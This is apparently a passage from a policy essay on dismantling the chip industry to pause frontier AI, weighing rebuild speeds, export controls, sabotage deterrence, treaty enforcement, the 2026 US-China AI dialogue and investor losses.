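The durations are hypothetical. If both countries rebuild at the same speed, dismantling more of the industry gives more warning without increasing the violator's lead. But if one country always takes 50% longer than the other, dismantling more increases the faster country's lead, which gives the slower country good reason to refuse or to prepare secretly for a quicker start.

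It isn't clear whether China or the United States and its allies would rebuild faster. Most former ASML and Zeiss engineers would live in Europe, so the United States would depend on its allies to get them back to work, and those allies might not agree that it was time to rebuild. China would have fewer people who had worked with EUV machines, but a single government could give the order, and its engineers have already spent years re-creating foreign equipment. The allies would probably finish first if they cooperated, but China might if they spent two or three years arguing.

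China's progress in chip-making also weakens the leverage that could bring it into an agreement. The United States and its allies can now refuse to sell China EUV machines or to service its older chipmaking machines. IFP recommends tightening such controls to give the United States more time and leverage. In July 2026, Asia Times described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Both views could be right, because controls can slow China for several years while giving it a reason to replace its suppliers.

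China will be making chips with its own EUV machines by about 2030 if its lithography projects stay on schedule. An agreement signed before then could rely on ASML's sales records and the company's refusal to supply parts. A later agreement would require dismantling a separate Chinese supply chain that outsiders know much less about. China would probably ask for more in return for giving up something it had built at great expense.

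The same problem appears in Gan's model, where a follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That is too quick for an agreement to hold at the assumed cost of monitoring. Unequal prospects also make an agreement less stable. If the leader expected to end a race with 60% of the control over the future instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from the pause, and cooperation would end in month 2.9.

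Smaller countries are a lesser problem as long as both great powers take part. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which proposed the draft treaty discussed earlier, argues that no outside country could then make state-of-the-art AI hardware. It wants to attract the remaining countries by offering them supervised access to the members' computing clusters. But the members would have much less computing power to offer after dismantling.

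### What other states could do

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter one another by threatening sabotage. If one country seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disrupt that country's AI project, covertly at first and by attacking data centers if necessary.

This threat is more believable against a forbidden chip plant than against a data center under Plan A. A plant takes years to build and can't be moved, so other countries don't have to act within days. They also wouldn't risk most of their own economy, since the agreement would already have removed their AI data centers and fabs. Gan's problem, that the threat is too dangerous to carry out, is also smaller, because a country can stop a rival's plant without restarting its own AI development.

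Sabotage could itself end the agreement if the target turned out to be a harmless factory. The larger problem is that the most likely violators have nuclear weapons. Schell wrote in a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, that if Russia broke a treaty on nuclear abolition, other countries could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Much the same would be true if the United States or China openly rebuilt its chip industry and defended it.

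MIRI's proposal relies on gradual escalation, from sanctions to cyberattacks to seizing or disabling hardware. Countries that left the agreement would still face these measures if they raced towards superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, and the 2025 bombing of Iran lengthened its path to a bomb by only about half a year. Attacks on chip plants should delay a violator for longer, because it would need to replace hundreds of specialised machines that nobody else was making.

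Schelling mentioned a more peaceful possibility. If disarmament collapsed, the two sides might agree to rearm together, each up to a small arsenal, with the treaty's inspectors still in place. He was only half hopeful about this, since a nuclear crisis might be over in weeks. If a chip agreement collapsed, the parties would have years to negotiate something similar. They could agree to rebuild at the same pace and show each other every plant before it opened, which would at least remove the reason to hurry.

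### Political support in late 2026

No government has proposed dismantling the chip industry. The boldest appeal from inside the AI industry came in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the ability to slow down AI that does AI research, but left open whether to use it.

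IFP found the letter's request vague enough to cover many different policies. Its own version of pacing would shift people and chips from the most dangerous automated research to products and safety work, and under it AI might still improve much faster than it does today. IFP also warned that public alarm could lead to badly designed measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centers. If a think tank that takes the risks seriously objects to banning new data centers, there is little support for dismantling the plants that make their chips.

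Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as an exchange of views on the risks and benefits of AI, with a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept the older term.

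The summit produced no binding limits. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Trump planned to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. An incident channel could still help later, since any agreement would need a quick way to ask about a suspicious site. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union also began with modest steps, including a hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles.

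Britain has proposed a broader agreement, though not a much stricter one. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, but it would not limit the number of chips.

Money is probably the largest obstacle. Davidson points out that Nvidia persuaded the American government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger resistance to destroying data centers and fabs. Investors have also priced in years of growth, so share prices would fall as soon as governments announced a serious plan. The commenter who proposed dismantling guessed that the loss would be at most twice the loss under Plan A, which would also stop much of the expected growth.

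Another participant thought this was too optimistic, because Plan A delays the benefits of advanced AI by about ten years and dismantling might delay them by a century. How much that difference matters to investors depends on how heavily they discount the future. At a real interest rate of 3%, a ten-year delay removes about 26% of a benefit's present value and a hundred-year delay removes about 95%, so Plan A would cost investors a little over a quarter as much as dismantling.

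The commenter then revised the guess to put the initial crash under Plan A at 30–50% of the crash under dismantling, because investors wouldn't trust governments to let AI development resume. If that is right, a government that could survive announcing Plan A would still have to accept losses two to three times as large to dismantle the industry. Those losses would also grow each year as companies build more plants and more of the economy depends on AI.
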